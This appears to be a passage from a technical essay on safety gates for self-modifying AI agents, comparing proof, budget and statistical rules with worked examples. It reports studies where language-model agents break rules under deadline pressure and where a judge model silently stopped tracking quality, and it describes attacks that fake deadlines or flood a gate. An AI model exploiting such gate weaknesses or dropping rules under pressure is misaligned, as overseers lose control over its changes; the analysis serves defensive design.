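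No box in this model can do harm, so the model leaves out the main reason for having a gate. It also assumes that the resources each evaluation needs are known in advance, which suits a fixed set of tests better than a proof search of unknown length.

### Six candidate rules

The table compares six rules. For the first three, the agent adopts a change only if it has a proof.

| Rule | Is it safe? | What it takes to run | When it fails |
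|---|---|---|---|
| Prove or never change | Yes, if the axioms are true | A proof checker | No proof exists and the search never ends |
| Fixed budget, then keep the old program | Yes, if the axioms are true | A clock | The proof needs slightly more time |
| Doubling budgets | Yes, if the axioms are true | A clock | A deadline comes during a repeated search |
| Myopic rule | Depends on what the agent does when it stops | An estimate before each step | The benefit comes all at once |
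| Verified fallback with later checking | Yes, for harm the monitor detects in time | A quick check in every control cycle | The harm stays hidden |
| Statistical gate | Yes, for average scores, up to a set error limit | Simple arithmetic and many tests | Disasters are rare or improvements are small |

The Gödel machine's rule is **prove or never change**. Its safety doesn't depend on when the search ends, because an unfinished proof doesn't permit any change. But the rule doesn't determine when to stop searching, so the agent can end up worse off than if it had never searched.

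**Fixed budget.** Adding a time limit solves that problem with almost no overhead, and a rough limit is often good enough. In the break-even model with 1,000 steps left, the best limit, 327 steps, yields a gain of 44.5, while limits of 200 and 500 steps still yield 38.6 and 35.4. Designers still need a reasonable estimate of how likely the search is to succeed, and any limit will sometimes end a search just before it would have found a proof.

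If the designers have no idea how long a proof will take, the agent can double its time limit after each failed attempt, as Russell and Subramanian's universal program does. Suppose the first limit is 1 minute and a proof takes 33 minutes. The first six attempts use up 63 minutes, so the agent finds the proof after 96 minutes, compared with 33 under a single 60-minute limit. The agent avoids this loss if it can save its work between attempts. If no proof exists, the attempts continue forever unless the designers also set an overall limit.

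The **myopic rule** is tractable only if its estimates are quick. If the agent spends 10 seconds on an estimate before each minute of search, estimates take up a seventh of its time. The rule also never starts on the 50-step proof. Callaway and colleagues' method can look further ahead, but it first has to learn from similar decisions.

With runtime assurance, the designers do the computationally demanding proofs in advance to verify a fallback, so the agent can adopt a change without deliberation. But the monitor that triggers the fallback may miss a change that slowly corrupts the agent's goals.

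Statistical gates based on e-values keep their error guarantee whenever testing stops, as the definition of safety requires. Gao and colleagues proved that TRUST's guarantee also holds if the run of changes ends early because of the results so far. But TRUST limits the share of accepted changes that are harmful, which is weaker than limiting the chance of accepting any harmful change. Stricter gates can block nearly all changes. In Gao and colleagues' 30 runs of 30 rounds each, one version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no changes, and another accepted three in total.

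### Keep the old program or adopt the new one?

A rule for when to stop deliberating must also specify what the agent does next. If the proof search is interrupted before it finishes, a rule that defaults to the old program leaves the agent unchanged, while a rule that defaults to the new one makes the agent adopt a change it hasn't proven safe.

Suppose a change has a 20 percent chance of containing a harmful flaw. Each hour of checking has an even chance of exposing the flaw if there is one. An agent that checks for four hours and adopts the change if it finds nothing has a 1.25 percent chance of adopting a flawed one. If somebody interrupts it after one hour and it adopts the change anyway, the chance is 10 percent. If it keeps the old program instead, the chance is zero.

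The theory of the value of computation assumes that an agent takes whatever action looks best when it stops thinking. This makes sense for a chess program, which has to make some move. If designers used the same rule for self-modification, the agent would adopt any change that looked good when time ran out, which would remove the proof gate.

Keeping the old program when deliberation ends works only as well as that program does. The robot at the gap can stop testing at any time because it loses nothing by walking away. The robot that will run out of fuel under its current routine has no harmless default. Keeping that routine meets the definition of safety, since the robot adopts no harmful change, but the robot still runs out of fuel. The designers therefore have to check separately that the default action is acceptable.

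### A layered rule

The candidates have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them:

1. Before the agent starts, the designers set a time budget for evaluating each kind of change.
2. If the agent can undo a change and limit the harm it does in the meantime, the change only has to pass a statistical gate. The agent stores the old program and continues to monitor the new one.
3. Every other change needs a proof. If the agent doesn't find one within the budget, it keeps the old program.

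*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes a similar rule for a commercial platform that automatically improves AI agents. A change can go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and measured how well its automatic judge agrees with a trusted one. Otherwise a person has to decide. The layered rule requires a proof in some cases where the platform would ask a person.

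The agent also needs a rule for changes it isn't sure it can undo. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own abilities, treats a tool as irreversible if nobody has registered its effects. The layered rule can treat changes with unregistered effects the same way.

Suppose an agent schedules deliveries for 1,000 hours and earns 100 units an hour. It considers ten reversible changes to its route planner, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit an hour. It also considers an irreversible change to the code it uses to evaluate later changes. This change has a 90 percent chance of adding 10 units an hour and a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that ends all earnings.

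The agent spends 10 hours evaluating each planner change, one after another, and then 50 hours on the irreversible change. Each hour of testing or proof search subtracts 5 units. The tests accept 60 percent of good planner changes and 1 percent of bad ones, while a proof search succeeds for 10 percent of the good ones. If the irreversible change is good, the agent has a 30 percent chance of proving it. The tests can't detect the flaw it might have, so they accept it 60 percent of the time whether it is good or bad.

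The table shows the average gain compared with never changing anything, assuming that each evaluation uses its full budget and the changes don't affect one another.

| Rule | Ten planner changes | Irreversible change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered rule | 2,288 | 2,045 | 4,333 |
| Prove everything | −28 | 2,045 | 2,018 |
| Test everything | 2,288 | −760 | 1,528 |
| Adopt everything immediately | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

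The layered rule does best because it uses tests where mistakes are small and proof where a mistake could be fatal. It is tractable because the agent only has to follow budgets the designers have already set. The budgets don't need to be exact. The 50-hour proof search is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3 percent chance of proving a good change.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the tests can't detect the flaw. If the tests accepted a flawed version only 1 percent of the time, testing the irreversible change would yield 4,255 units, about twice as much as looking for a proof. So reversibility is an imperfect guide to which changes need proof. The designers also have to ask which kinds of harm their tests would miss.

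### When the agent misjudges what it can undo

If the agent misclassifies the irreversible change as reversible and only tests it, it loses 760 units on average instead of gaining 2,045. The difference of 2,805 units is more than it gains from all ten planner changes.

Such mistakes are easy to make. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 600 tasks that each required it to change an agent's settings, tools or supporting software and provide a way to undo the change. For 197 of the 478 changes that worked, the undo procedure failed a test of restoring the earlier state under varied conditions. For example, if a change raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the agent can restore the old limit only if it recorded the 30. If the setting didn't exist before, the agent has to delete it.

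In principle, 191 of these 197 changes were reversible: a separate program could undo them using a wider range of undo operations and information that the model didn't have. An agent should therefore test its undo procedure before relying on it. The tests covered only the simulated state of the agent's own software, not the agent's effects on anything else.

Even a working undo may not reverse what the agent has done to the world, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) also points out. Wang and Qi tested how well an undo restores an agent's behaviour on airline customer-service tasks. When they restored a saved copy of the old instructions, the agent behaved like the original, apart from normal variation. When they hid the old instructions and had a model write the undo, the agent's behaviour remained measurably different from the original.

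While in use, the changes altered the outcome of 17 percent of tasks beyond normal variation, and restoring the old version can't repair those outcomes. Nearly as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure, so the average score hardly moved and a gate based on it would have detected little. The study covered only three changes and 50 tasks, but it shows why the layered rule must both keep a backup and limit harm during a trial. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly recommends stronger evidence for changes that are harder to reverse.

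The gate can also stop working without anyone noticing. Wang and Qi's platform used a language model to score training data, partly on whether a few tasks dominated it. In the setting the platform used, the model gave the same score in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and the platform reported no error. Wang and Qi found the problem when they removed all information about the imbalance and the score did not change.

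A statistical guarantee is useless if the scores behind it don't track quality. Measuring a judge's reliability also takes many test cases. The judge must reject about 59 separate failures without a mistake before we can be 95 percent confident that it wrongly passes no more than 5 percent of failures, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

### False deadlines

Someone who wants an agent to adopt a bad change has a reason to rush the agent, as sellers already do with buyers. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2016) showed that under mild conditions a seller profits by making it harder or more expensive for customers to come back after looking elsewhere. Buyers end up with less suitable products and often pay more. In experiments reported in *Commitment and cheap talk in search deterrence* (Pan and Zhao, 2023), sellers falsely claimed that their offers were about to expire, and these claims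 affected how buyers searched even though they were not binding.

Deadlines can also lead AI agents to break rules. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave language models tasks that were hard or impossible to complete without breaking a rule. In one, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, but the fastest train arrived five hours late. Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71 to 55 percent, while its success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent. Asking it to check its own plan for violations didn't prevent the fall.

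Jiang and Tang also tried hiding signs of urgency from the part of the agent that planned. This reduced the fall from 22 to about 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o. They tested older models, and the deadlines in the tasks were genuine, so the results don't show how often a false deadline would fool a current agent.

Under the layered rule, a false deadline can block an irreversible change but can't cause an agent to adopt one. If an attacker persuades the delivery agent to abandon its proof search at the start, the loss is limited to the 2,045 units the agent could have expected to gain.

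The danger comes from adding an exception for emergencies, such as letting the agent skip the proof when a deadline is close. An attacker who can fake the deadline and suggest the change can choose one with a fatal flaw, and the agent could lose up to 100,000 units. If the exception saves 1,000 units in a real emergency and loses the full 100,000 in a fake one, it is worthwhile only if more than about 99 percent of apparent emergencies are real. The attacker can lower the share that are real by faking more of them.

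But an agent with no exception will sometimes fail in a real emergency, such as when the robot is running out of fuel. A safer compromise is to let the agent respond to deadlines it can measure, like the time its fuel will run out, using only reversible changes or a proved fallback. This doesn't help if an attacker creates a real deadline, for example by draining the tank. The agent then needs a default action that is safe even with an empty tank.

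A false deadline does less damage to a statistical gate based on e-values, because the gate's error guarantee still holds when testing stops early. An attacker could instead submit many harmful changes in the hope that one passes by chance. An error limit for the whole run prevents this, but the attacker can then use up the error allowance with useless proposals, so that later improvements must pass a much stricter test. Designers could give each source of proposals its own share of the allowance, so that a flood from one source doesn't make the gate stricter for the others.
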